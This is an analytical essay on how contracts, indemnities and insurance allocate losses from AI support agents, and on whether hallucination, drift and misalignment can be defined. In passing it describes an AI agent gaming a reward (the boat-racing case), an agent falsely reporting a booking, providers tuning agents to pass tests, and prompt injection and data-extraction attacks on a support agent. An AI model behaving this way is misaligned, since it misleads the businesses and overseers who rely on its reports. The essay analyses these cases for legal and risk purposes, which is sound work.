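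The two laws may treat a dishonest user differently. Suppose a customer hides instructions in a message to trick the agent into approving a refund. This is foreseeable human behaviour, so it could count as misuse under the AI Act's definition. But the Directive's preamble limits foreseeable use to what results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would probably exclude this trick. A contract that makes the provider responsible for "foreseeable misuse" should adopt one of these meanings or, better, list the misuses the parties mean.

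### What a warning changes

A provider's warning that output may be wrong makes an error easier to foresee for anyone who gives or receives the warning. Businesses often pass it on to their customers.

Between the provider and the retailer, the warning mostly helps the provider, because it suggests that the provider never promised accuracy. Without a breach, remoteness does not arise. If there was a breach, the warning makes it hard for the provider to argue that false answers were too remote a result of it. The provider could still cite *The Achilleas* (2008), in which a company returned a hired ship late and the owner lost money on the next hire. The House of Lords refused to award most of that loss, and some of the judges reasoned that the company had never accepted responsibility for it, however foreseeable it was.

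An insurer would have a poor argument, at least in Arizona and New York, that a retailer that accepted the warning knew about its losses in advance, because a general statement that a model makes mistakes identifies no particular loss. The warning would matter more if the retailer had written in its insurance application that it knew of no problems with the agent.

A customer who has read a warning that answers may be wrong will find it harder to prove that she reasonably relied on an answer, but the warning also proves that the retailer foresaw the error. The warning's value probably depends on what the customer can do about it. "Answers may be wrong" at the bottom of a chat doesn't tell her which answers to doubt. "Check the returns page before you travel", with a link, is more useful, but Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page.

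Warnings have the least effect under the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that could go wrong, and it cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. But a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault. If the agent had told the customer to read the bookcase's assembly sheet, and she ignored the sheet's instruction to fix the bookcase to the wall, she might recover less. A general notice that the agent can make mistakes would be much weaker evidence of fault. The specific warning is also risky for the retailer, which would have to explain why it let the agent give advice about bookcases at all.

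## Indemnities and other triggers that do not name a fault

A contract can avoid many arguments about what went wrong inside a model by tying payment to an event outside it, such as a lawsuit. The large model providers already do this for copyright. Suppose the retailer uses its provider's model to write a guide to choosing a sofa, and a design magazine sues, alleging that three paragraphs copy one of its articles. The retailer can invoke a copyright indemnity by sending the provider the magazine's complaint. It doesn't have to show that the model memorised the article, or even that the magazine is right, because an allegation is enough to trigger the provider's duty to defend.

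### Copyright indemnities

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Anthropic all promise to defend paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. All four exclude trademark claims over the use of output in trade. They also exclude uses of output that the customer knew, or should have known, would probably infringe, but their other conditions differ.

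| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | The customer must leave them on and, for products it can configure, add the safeguards Microsoft lists | No cover if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use them | No cover if the customer disabled, changed or disregarded them | No such condition in the indemnity |
| Edited output | Cover continues unless the customer should have known the edit was likely to infringe | No cover if the customer modified the output or combined it with others' products | Covers only unmodified output | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edit or combination |
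| The customer's own material | The customer needs the right to use it | Same | Same, for data used to customise the model or output | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from it |
| Further exceptions | Products outside its list | Beta services, synthetic voices, content from third parties | Previews, free services, use after a rights holder's notice | Patented inventions in the output, breach of the terms |

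OpenAI's output indemnity also depends on the type of subscription. It covers "Enterprise" customers, a term that includes its education and healthcare plans but apparently not ChatGPT Business, which a small retailer is more likely to buy.

Anthropic's usual limit of 12 months' fees does not apply to its indemnity, so a retailer that pays $60,000 a year could have cover for a $1 million judgment. But Anthropic controls the defence and pays only what a court awards or what the claimant receives under a settlement Anthropic has approved. If the retailer had to destroy 20,000 printed copies of the sofa guide, it would bear that cost itself.

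### Where judgement returns

It is easy to prove that a claim was made, but often harder to prove that the indemnity's conditions were met. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of its Azure OpenAI service to instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, apply filters that depend on the use, and test for copied material. The customer must keep the test report and, when it makes a claim, show that it complied.

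A dated record of the settings would prove that the retailer had switched on a filter. Compliance with the testing requirement is harder to prove, because the customer must address "significant ongoing reproduction" of other people's content. Suppose the retailer finds three copied passages in 1,000 outputs, changes its instructions, and finds one in the next 1,000. Microsoft could argue that one copied passage in 1,000 outputs is still significant. The parties would then be arguing over the model's error rate, which the indemnity had seemed to make irrelevant.

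The list of safeguards can also change. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) explains that since August the condition has applied to every covered product with configurable controls, even if the customer keeps the default settings. Microsoft keeps the list on a separate page and generally gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that it clarified its terms on output again in November. A customer therefore needs dated copies of both the list and the terms. Berry (2025), an analyst who studies Microsoft's licensing, predicted that few customers would meet the conditions.

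Cover may depend on how a customer obtained the model. Microsoft extends its commitment to Anthropic models that it supplies inside covered products. But according to SAMexpert, if a customer connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, Microsoft doesn't cover that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

Editing the output can also put cover at risk. Suppose an employee shortens the sofa guide, adds photographs and publishes it on the retailer's website, but leaves the three disputed paragraphs unchanged. Read literally, OpenAI's exception removes cover, because the retailer modified the output and combined it with other companies' products. Almost every business does this, so an arbitrator might look for a narrower reading. Anthropic's exception applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the changes,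 which would leave the three paragraphs covered. The retailer should keep the model's original text, since under either wording it may have to prove which parts the model wrote and which its staff wrote.

The exception for what a customer should have known raises the usual problem of whose knowledge counts. Google also ends cover for output that the customer uses after receiving notice of a claim from the rights holder. This test is easier to apply because the date of a letter is easy to prove. However, it lets a rights holder end the cover for future use by sending a notice, even if the claim turns out to be baseless.

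### A claim against the deployer

Liability insurance can apply the same kind of trigger to a wider range of complaints. Testudo, an insurance start-up, sells cover for third-party claims to businesses that deploy generative AI. Leung and colleagues include it in their comparison of AI insurance products.

Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly tells a landlord that 40 sofas meet the fire-safety rules for rented homes, and the landlord claims $32,000 to replace them. Under a policy with a retention of $25,000, the insurer would pay $7,000 if the retailer is liable for the full amount. The landlord's letter proves that there is a claim, so nobody needs to decide whether the agent's answer was a hallucination.

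But if the policy covers only claims arising from generative AI, the retailer has to prove that AI was involved. That could be difficult if a salesperson read the landlord the agent's answer over the phone. Requiring only a loose causal link would help the retailer here, unlike under an AI exclusion.

Policies of this type usually cover claims that the business first receives and reports during the policy period, so a business might hold back a complaint until it has bought more cover. It might also settle too generously to keep a good customer. Insurers commonly respond by asking about known problems before selling a policy and requiring their consent to any settlement. As with other liability cover, mistaken refunds would remain uninsured.

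### Harm of a listed kind

A contract could instead pay when an AI system leads to one of a list of harms. The EU's AI Act contains such a list in its definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
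- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report any incident that meets this definition to a public authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The definition was not written to trigger payments, and it would work unevenly if the parties copied it into a contract.

If a bookcase falls on a customer and breaks her hip, hospital records prove serious harm cheaply. Proving the link to the agent, which may have told her that the bookcase did not need fixing to the wall, is expensive. The word "indirectly" makes the link easier to prove, but it must still be proved. A claim that the résumé screener breached fundamental rights is much harder, since the parties might have to wait years for a court to decide it.

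The parties could make the report to the authority the trigger, because anyone can check whether a dated report exists. But the provider decides whether to file it, and a provider that owed $100,000 once it filed would have a strong reason to conclude that its system probably played no part in the incident. The support agent is probably not high-risk, so there might be no duty to report.

A list of physical harms leaves out nearly all the retailer's usual losses, such as refunds and invented discounts. It can also shift costs to the customer. Microsoft defines "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of its service could result in death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must pay Microsoft's damages and legal costs for claims arising from such use, without limit, even if the claimant alleges that Microsoft was negligent. If the retailer's agent ran on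 a Microsoft service, using it to give advice about bookcases might well count as High-Risk Use.

### A failed audit or test

AIUC-1, the certification standard that AIUC developed for AI agents, combines a yearly audit with technical tests at least once a quarter. The tests cover hallucinations and unsafe use of tools, among other things. A provider could promise the retailer $18,000 for each quarter in which the agent fails. The tester's report would be enough to prove the failure, and the retailer would not have to trace any loss. (Performance guarantees such as Munich Re's aiSure use a measured score in a similar way.)

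The tester still has to define a wrong answer, but does so in advance, through its choice of questions and its grading instructions. The retailer may never see those instructions. Testing is also expensive for a contract of this size. Four tests a year at $10,000 each, the lowest price in Armilla's range for assessing a model, would cost two-thirds as much as the model itself.

A provider could tune the agent to the test, or run it with unusually cautious settings during testing. AIUC also has mixed incentives, because it wrote the standard and sells insurance. It loses money if it insures a certified agent that fails often, but it may also want certification to be easy enough to attract customers.

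Trout, who works at AIUC, and colleagues compare such standards with those of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. They recommend that insurers use audits when deciding whom to cover, and suggest that reinsurers might encourage insurers to make some standards a minimum requirement. A retailer that failed an audit would then lose its insurance rather than receive a payment.

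### Basis risk in two quarters

A contract that pays when the agent fails a test will sometimes pay nothing when the agent causes a loss. Suppose the agent passes if it gets no more than 10 of 500 test questions wrong. In January it gets four wrong and passes. In February it starts telling customers in two postal districts that assembly is free, and 150 of them hold the retailer to the promise, at a cost of $120 each. The retailer loses $18,000 and receives nothing, because none of the test questions mentioned assembly.

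In April the agent fails 25 questions, mostly because the testers get it to reveal staff discount codes. The codes have expired and no customer has asked for one. The provider owes the retailer $18,000 for the quarter, even though the agent harmed nobody in that time.

The next table imagines 100 quarters, with a loss of $18,000 in 10 of them.

| | Loss | No loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fails the test | 6 | 9 | 15 |
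| Agent passes the test | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The contract pays in 15 quarters, so its average cost is $2,700 a quarter, of which $1,620 is for quarters without a loss. The retailer benefits from those payments, but they may come years before or after it needs them, and it still bears four of its 10 losses itself. A policy that paid for every actual loss would cost an average of $1,800 a quarter, excluding the expense of investigating claims.

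Drawing the test questions from the retailer's own chats would make the results track its losses more closely. The parties could also require proof of a loss in addition to a failed test. That would prevent the April payment, but it would still not cover the February loss, and it would bring back the disputes over causation that the test was supposed to avoid.

A copyright indemnity has much less basis risk for legal costs, because the lawsuit that triggers the indemnity also creates those costs. It has more basis risk for the retailer's other losses, such as the printed guides.

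### Payment per resolved conversation

Some sellers charge only for successful work, which lets them avoid defining failure. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its support agent, Fin, resolves. Des Traynor, a co-founder, describes this as "charging when we did the work properly" in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026).

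A resolution can be confirmed or assumed. It is confirmed when the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for example by writing "Ok thanks", according to Fin's pricing page. It is assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help, which means 24 hours of silence according to Macha, a competitor. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* (2026), from My AskAI, another competitor, adds that Intercom uses its own model to determine which conversations count, and that it also charges when some set procedures end with a transfer to staff.

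Silence is weak evidence of success. A silent customer may have got her answer, but she may also have given up, phoned the shop or bought a lamp elsewhere. Thanks are not much better evidence that the answer was true. A customer who is wrongly told she has 60 days to return a lamp will probably write "Ok thanks", and the retailer will pay $0.99 for an answer that later costs it $180.

Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67%. At that rate, and with one question per conversation, the retailer would pay $6,633 a month for 6,700 resolutions. Suppose 4,700 of those resolutions are assumed, and the retailer surveys a random 200 of the customers involved. If all 200 reply and 40 say their problem remained, the retailer is paying about $930 a month for unresolved conversations. In practice, many would ignore the survey, and annoyed customers might be more likely to answer it.

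A stricter definition could require that the customer not contact the retailer again about the same order, by any channel, for seven days. The retailer could check this from its own records, but customers who gave up would still count as successes.

The vendor would earn more by making staff hard to reach, since a request for a person prevents an assumed resolution. The retailer could avoid fees by offering every customer a person at the end of the chat, but staff cost $5 per question, so this would cost more than it saved. The conflict is sharper in Fin's sales version. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin rates a prospective buyer as qualified under the customer's criteria and $0.99 when it rates the buyer as unqualified, so Intercom earns about ten times as much when its own agent rates a buyer as qualified.

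### The five triggers compared

| Trigger | Who verifies it | Cost of proof | How someone could game it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim | The provider, from the complaint and the customer's records | Low for the claim, higher for safeguards and edits | A customer asks for copied text and hides what it knew | False answers, trademark claims, withdrawn stock |
| Other liability claim | The insurer | Low for the claim, higher if AI's role is in doubt | A business delays reporting complaints or settles too generously | Mistaken refunds and other losses nobody complains about |
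| Listed harm | Doctors or surveyors for the harm, often a court for its cause | Low for an injury, high for a breach of rights | A provider avoids filing a report | Most purely financial losses |
| Failed test | An outside tester | About $10,000 a test in the example | A provider tunes the agent to the test | Losses from faults the test misses |
| Resolved conversation | The vendor's model, unless the retailer checks | Almost nothing to count, some staff time to survey | A vendor makes staff hard to reach | Any loss larger than the fee |

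### Why copyright and not accuracy

The generous copyright indemnities require only a claim, not proof of copying, and providers could use the same trigger for false statements. The existence of Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was as easy to verify as that of any copyright claim, and a promise to defend such cases would not need a definition of hallucination. Copying is easier to prove than falsehood, because a lawyer can compare the sofa guide with the magazine article, while the truth of an answer about returns depends on the retailer's documents and promises. But since the indemnities don't require such proof, the difficulty of defining an error cannot be the main reason the four providers' output indemnities cover only intellectual property.

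Control explains more, because the provider chooses the training data and builds the filters that block copied text. Microsoft makes customers responsible for their inputs because they "solely control" them. The retailer controls the documents its agent searches, and whether an answer is true often depends on those documents. IPsoft builds AI features partly on other companies' technology. Its indemnity excludes infringement by output, although a claim against its customers would be just as easy to verify. IPsoft is only one vendor and its terms date from 2024, but the exclusion fits a company with less control over the underlying models.

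Expected cost matters too, because copyright claims against ordinary businesses over AI output seem to have been rare, while AI support agents routinely give wrong answers. Providers also have their own reasons to fight copyright claims. Rights holders already sue them over training data, and a provider that controls its customer's defence can keep the customer's own lawyer from losing a case that sets a precedent for the whole industry.

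Competition probably explains why the vendors made these promises almost together, since copying did not become easier to prove in autumn 2023. According to the law firm Proskauer, Microsoft announced its commitment on 7 September 2023, IBM followed on 28 September, and Google and then OpenAI came soon after. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes Anthropic's later indemnity. Microsoft said that it wanted to address customers' concerns about liability, and Google Cloud presented its indemnities as a reason to use its products with confidence. Once one large vendor had offered protection, a rival's product without it would have been harder to sell to a cautious legal department.

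Competition alone has not produced accuracy indemnities, although customers worry about wrong answers as well. It has produced offers like Intercom's, in which the vendor risks its $0.99 fee and the customer bears the rest of the loss. Competition seems to push vendors towards promises they can afford, and they cannot afford to cover a common error that costs 180 times the fee.

The treatment of agents supports this view. An agent's payment appears on a bank statement, so it is one of the easiest events to verify. Yet OpenAI's service terms, which promise to defend customers over copied text, also make customers responsible for the actions and transactions of its agents. The customer decides what access and instructions an agent receives, so a provider that covered the resulting payments would be insuring the customer's choices.

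## What the drafting difficulty shows about the categories

AI vendors and insurers often tie payment to a lawsuit, a test score or a customer's silence, and they seldom define hallucination or misalignment in public. That suggests an argument about the categories themselves:

1. Parties with money at stake want definitions that a court can apply.
2. For hallucination and misalignment, they mostly use lists, examples or substitutes.
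3. If the categories had clear boundaries, the parties would have defined them.
4. The categories are therefore vague.

### Do the steps hold?

Parties generally want clear definitions. Insurers are looking for them to avoid "the costly ambiguities of the past", according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*. But the people who negotiate a contract may not bear the cost of a later dispute. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, point out that some advisers get paid only if the parties sign, and that a party who asks for precise wording about failure may seem to expect it. A provider that proposed a long clause on hallucination might lose the sale. Habit matters too. Choi, Gulati and colleagues (2023) observe in *Contract Production in M&A Markets* that in busy markets such as corporate bonds, everyone uses the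 standard form despite its known drawbacks.

The evidence that parties avoid defining these categories is limited, because Leung and colleagues worked from public material and the wording of signed policies is generally not public. An insurer may already have a good definition of hallucination that outsiders have not seen.

Even if contracts do tend to replace terms such as "hallucination" with things that are easier to measure, that does not show the terms are vague. A van insurer might charge by the miles a fleet drives at night instead of by how often its drivers speed. Speeding is clearly defined, but recording every instance is expensive.

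Lists and examples can also have an innocent explanation. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) recommends a vague term with precise illustrations in some cases where a precise term alone would leave gaps or let the other side evade it. If the retailer's contract prohibited only "invented discounts", an agent's invented offer of free assembly would not breach it. "Unauthorised offers, such as discounts or free assembly" is a better clause, although neither example is vague.

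Precise wording can also fail because nobody foresaw what would happen. Before Covid, insurers wanted to cover small outbreaks but not large ones, so they wrote detailed terms such as radius clauses, which cover disease within a set distance of a business. These clauses were not vague, since anyone can measure a radius. But the wording did not account for a pandemic, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and British courts made insurers accept almost 40,000 claims they would otherwise have refused.

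### Four kinds of indeterminacy

"Vague" is often a loose name for four different problems, which merger contracts illustrate well:

- **Ambiguity** means that a term has several meanings. When the investment firm Cerberus backed out of buying United Rentals for $5 billion, the parties disagreed over whether their contract limited United Rentals to a $100 million fee or let it force the sale through. The court chose the fee, which settled the question.
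- **Vagueness** means that a term has borderline cases. A buyer can often withdraw after a "material" adverse change in the company it is buying. A 60% fall in long-term earnings is surely material and a 1% fall is not, but no one can say exactly where the line is.
- **Relativity** means that the answer depends on a chosen standard. Two bad quarters might be material to an investor who plans to resell the company soon, but not to a competitor that plans to keep it for decades.
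- **Missing evidence** means that the term is clear but the facts are hard to prove. As Choi and Triantis note, parties can write a precise promise of confidentiality and still find it very costly to show that someone broke it.

The retailer and its provider could find out which problem they have by imagining that they had complete logs and a reliable account of the model's inner workings. If that would end their dispute, they lack only evidence. If not, they could agree on one meaning and one standard. Any remaining disagreement would be about a borderline case.

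### The test applied to the three categories

Suppose a customer asks the agent when her wardrobe will arrive. The retailer's delivery page gives 14 days, and the agent answers "in about two weeks". The wardrobe takes 21 days. The answer is a hallucination if the word means "false", but not if it means "unsupported by the source". The parties can remove this ambiguity by choosing a meaning. They also need to choose a source, since the courier's timetable may give 21 days. Even then, "about two weeks" is vague. If the wardrobe arrives after 16 days, it is debatable whether the answer was false, though the parties could settle that by allowing a margin of two days.

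Drift is mainly relative to a baseline. An agent that is right 96% of the time in January, 92% in June and 94% in December has declined since January but improved since June. If the parties choose January as the baseline and count only a fall of three points or more, there is no drift in December. They may still lack the evidence to show this, because a small sample cannot reliably distinguish 94% from 93%, which would count as drift.

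Misalignment has all four problems. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to "be generous to loyal customers", and the agent refunds $150 for a scratched table to a customer who has bought from the shop twice in three years. Underwriters and researchers might disagree about whether to call this misalignment. The parties could agree on the researchers' meaning, take the retailer's intention as the standard, and somehow learn exactly why the agent paid. They still might not know whether the retailer intended the refund. The manager who wrote the instruction never thought about customers with two purchases, so there was no intention about this case for more evidence to reveal.

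| | Ambiguity | Relativity | Vagueness | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Serious: false or unsupported | Serious: which source counts | Minor: rounded or misleading answers | Minor: the chat log shows what the agent wrote |
| Drift | Moderate: any decline, or only one caused by new data | Serious: which baseline counts | Minor, once the parties agree on a number | Moderate: samples may be too small |
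| Misalignment | Serious: a misread request or a wrong goal | Serious: whose intention counts | Serious: cases nobody considered | Serious: why the agent acted |

The argument from drafting difficulty is therefore partly right about misalignment but mostly wrong about hallucination, because the parties can remove most of the difficulty there by making two choices.

### Vague on purpose

Choi and Triantis challenge the assumption that parties want definitions a court can easily apply. A merger contract could let the buyer withdraw if earnings fell by a stated percentage, which would be cheap to check. Few do, although lawyers predicted greater precision after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. (In one of the rare cases where a court did find a material adverse change, the contract had set a threshold of $50,000.)

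Their explanation is that the cost of a lawsuit can discourage bad claims. Suppose the provider must pay the retailer $60,000 for a "material failure" of the agent, and only the retailer knows whether one happened. Suppose also that the court is unreliable, and the retailer wins 60% of the time if there was a failure and 40% if there wasn't. A lawsuit is then worth $36,000 on average to a retailer with a good claim and $24,000 to one with a bad claim. If suing costs $30,000, only a retailer with a good claim will sue.

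A precise trigger, such as a score below 95%, would lack this filter. Because it is cheap to check, the retailer would claim whenever the score fell below the threshold, even if customers had simply asked harder questions. Choi and Triantis show that a vague clause can therefore work better than a precise one, even when the court is wrong more often than the precise measure. The advantage may be small. In one of their examples, the average loss from wrong outcomes and legal costs is $11.30 under the vague clause and $11.88 under the precise one.

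The filter works only if the cost of suing suits the amount at stake. If suing cost $30,000, nobody would sue over a $180 lamp, but even a bad claim for $2 million would be worth bringing. The parties can adjust the balance by fixing the damages in advance or making the loser pay both sides' costs. If $60,000 were at stake and each side's costs were $21,000, a retailer with a bad claim would expect to gain $3,000 by suing if each side paid its own costs, but to lose $1,200 if the loser paid both sides' costs.

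This is a good reason not to infer a vague category from a vague contract term, but the theory is less convincing as an explanation of AI contracts. The retailer often doesn't know whether the model or its own documents caused an error, so its decision to sue reveals less than the theory requires. Also, the parties to a merger choose a vague word over precise measures, whereas AI companies often replace "hallucination" with a score, a list or a claim. Strategic vagueness might explain why an insurer covers "hallucinations" without defining them, but it can't explain precise terms such as an uptime guarantee.

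### Negligence and "cyber event"

"Negligence" has no precise definition either, yet courts apply it every day. Judges have worked out what reasonable care means case by case, as they did for the cricket club in *Bolton v Stone*, and they might work out what counts as hallucination in the same way.

Private standards can speed this up. Trout and colleagues describe how Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body founded by insurers, studied devices that detect dangerous electrical arcs and cut the power. It reported on the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for the devices in late 1996, and by 1999 the American electrical code required them. No general law made companies follow the laboratory's standards, but codes, regulations and court decisions gradually began to refer to them. A standard for support agents might require a business to run 500 past questions through every new model,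 and a court could later treat a business that skipped this test as careless.

Trout and colleagues consider the comparison with electrical appliances imperfect because AI agents change much faster. They also argue that inconsistent policy language delays courts in settling the meaning of key terms. A ruling on "hallucination" in one insurer's policy may be of little use if the next insurer defines the word differently, and private arbitration usually sets no precedent. Negligence still shows that people can work with a vague category. But it has remained vague after centuries of cases, so it gives no reason to think that misalignment is more precise than it appears.

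Another objection is that disagreement over AI terms may be nothing special, since insurers have sold cyber cover for many years without agreeing on what a "cyber event" is. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, find that insurers now cover increasingly similar incidents, but that variations and exclusions still cause trouble and courts in some countries have yet to test the terms. One official definition they quote is circular, because it describes a cyber incident as a "cyber event" that harms the "cyber security" of an information system. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the lack of standard wording as one of the market's biggest traditional challenges, and notes that British insurers published guidance on defining a "major cyber event" only in November 2024. Reed Smith, another law firm, warns that most cyber policies refer to unauthorised access by a person,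 which may not include an attack that an AI system carries out by itself.

These differences can be expensive. *Inconsistencies in critical infrastructure clauses create uncertainty for cyber re/insurers* (Musselwhite, 2026) describes a study by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re of clauses about failures of power, telecoms and similar services. In the study's model of a one-in-50-year loss, the clauses could reduce claims as a share of premiums by a fifth, for example from 150% to 120%. The category is also changing, because governments increasingly treat data centres as critical infrastructure.

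The comparison does show that a market can work without a shared definition. Much of the variation comes from insurers choosing to sell different cover, which makes the term ambiguous between policies but doesn't make the idea of a cyberattack vague. Ransomware that locks a company's files is a clear case under almost any wording. Hallucination also has clear cases, such as a discount the agent invented. With misalignment, even an apparently obvious case, such as an agent reporting a courier booking it never made, could turn out to be a simple mistake. Fenwick expects AI wording to develop much as cyber wording did, but faster and in a more fragmented market. The retailer should not count on insurers agreeing on a definition before its next renewal.

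### Categories made to explain behaviour

Researchers did not design their categories to allocate losses. An engineer who wants to stop an agent from approving improper refunds needs to know whether it misread the returns page or learned to please customers, because the repairs differ. An insurer mainly needs to know how much money went out and whether its policy covers the payments. Similarly, a disability policy may pay if a patient cannot work for 90 days, without casting doubt on the doctor's diagnosis of a slipped disc.

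Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with insurance products and found that security specialists' categories don't always match insurance categories. Some threats that specialists list separately nearly always occur together for insurance purposes, while two that look alike to a specialist can fall under different policies. A category that is useful for technical research can therefore be awkward to use in a contract, and vice versa.

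This is probably the strongest objection, and it rules out any general conclusion that the research categories are defective. It doesn't fully justify misalignment as a category, though. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on an objective that differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans". Someone still has to decide which humans are relevant and what is good for them, whether or not anyone writes a contract.

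### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a designer who gives an AI system an objective with an employer who hires a worker. An ideal contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation. No one can write a contract that complete, and they argue that no one can write an objective that complete for a machine either. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

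On this view, misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and careful engineering will not eliminate them. Human contracts have the same gaps but usually work, because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who gets paid for each box she carries across a room. If there is a vase in her path, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation by breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies.

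The analogy also explains why measurable targets can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' example of a garage that paid its mechanics for completed repairs, which gave them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. A contract is sometimes better if it leaves out an easily measured result. The retailer's target for customer ratings had the same fault, and a contract with the provider could too. A provider that pays only for errors about return periods has little reason to prevent errors about delivery dates.

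Unlike a worker, an AI system doesn't bargain over its objective and has no interests of its own at first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict can still arise once training has given the system an objective that differs from what people want. They concede that outside penalties are hard to apply to a machine. A fine wouldn't deter an AI support agent, so they suggest building systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and score those actions lower.

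They wrote in 2018, and language models have since learned a great deal about what people condemn. The retailer's agent could probably explain, if asked, why it should not refund customers who don't qualify. But a model that knows what people condemn may still do it, as Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems showed.

### A contract about an unwritten intention

A contract that pays for misalignment has to specify the same intention that the system's designers and users could not fully specify. If the retailer could write down everything it wanted, it could put it all in the agent's instructions, and any failure would be a breach of a written instruction. Otherwise, the contract will probably have the same gaps as the instructions. The manager who forgot to tell the agent that ratings matter less than the returns page would likely leave that out of the contract too.

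The parties to the contract are two companies, which makes the position less hopeless than this suggests. Both can pay damages and lose customers, so outside pressures that don't affect a machine still affect them. An arbitrator can also fill a gap in the contract after the event, when everyone knows which case arose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give this as one reason to leave a contract incomplete, since a third party may later have better information than the drafters have now. The arbitrator would be too late to stop the agent from issuing 400 improper refunds, but could decide who should bear the $48,000.

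The parties could make use of this with a deliberately vague clause:

> An Obvious Departure is an action by the agent that the retailer's written instructions do not forbid, but that any reasonable shop manager who had read them would have refused to take.

The 400 refunds are Obvious Departures, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. The refund for the scratched table is not one, because reasonable managers could disagree about whether two purchases make a customer loyal. The retailer bears that loss, as it would if an employee had made the same decision.

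The provider could object that the clause makes it pay for the retailer's careless instructions. Economists who study incomplete contracts suggest giving control over unforeseen matters to the party whose decisions, where the contract doesn't specify them, have the larger effect on the joint result. The retailer chose the rating target and could have tested it, so there is a good case for making it bear part of the loss, perhaps half. The clause would also exclude most of the subtle cases that interest alignment researchers, such as an agent that follows a plausible reading of its instructions for the wrong reasons. If a reasonable manager might have acted as the agent did, the retailer could not prove a breach even with a complete record of the agent's reasoning.
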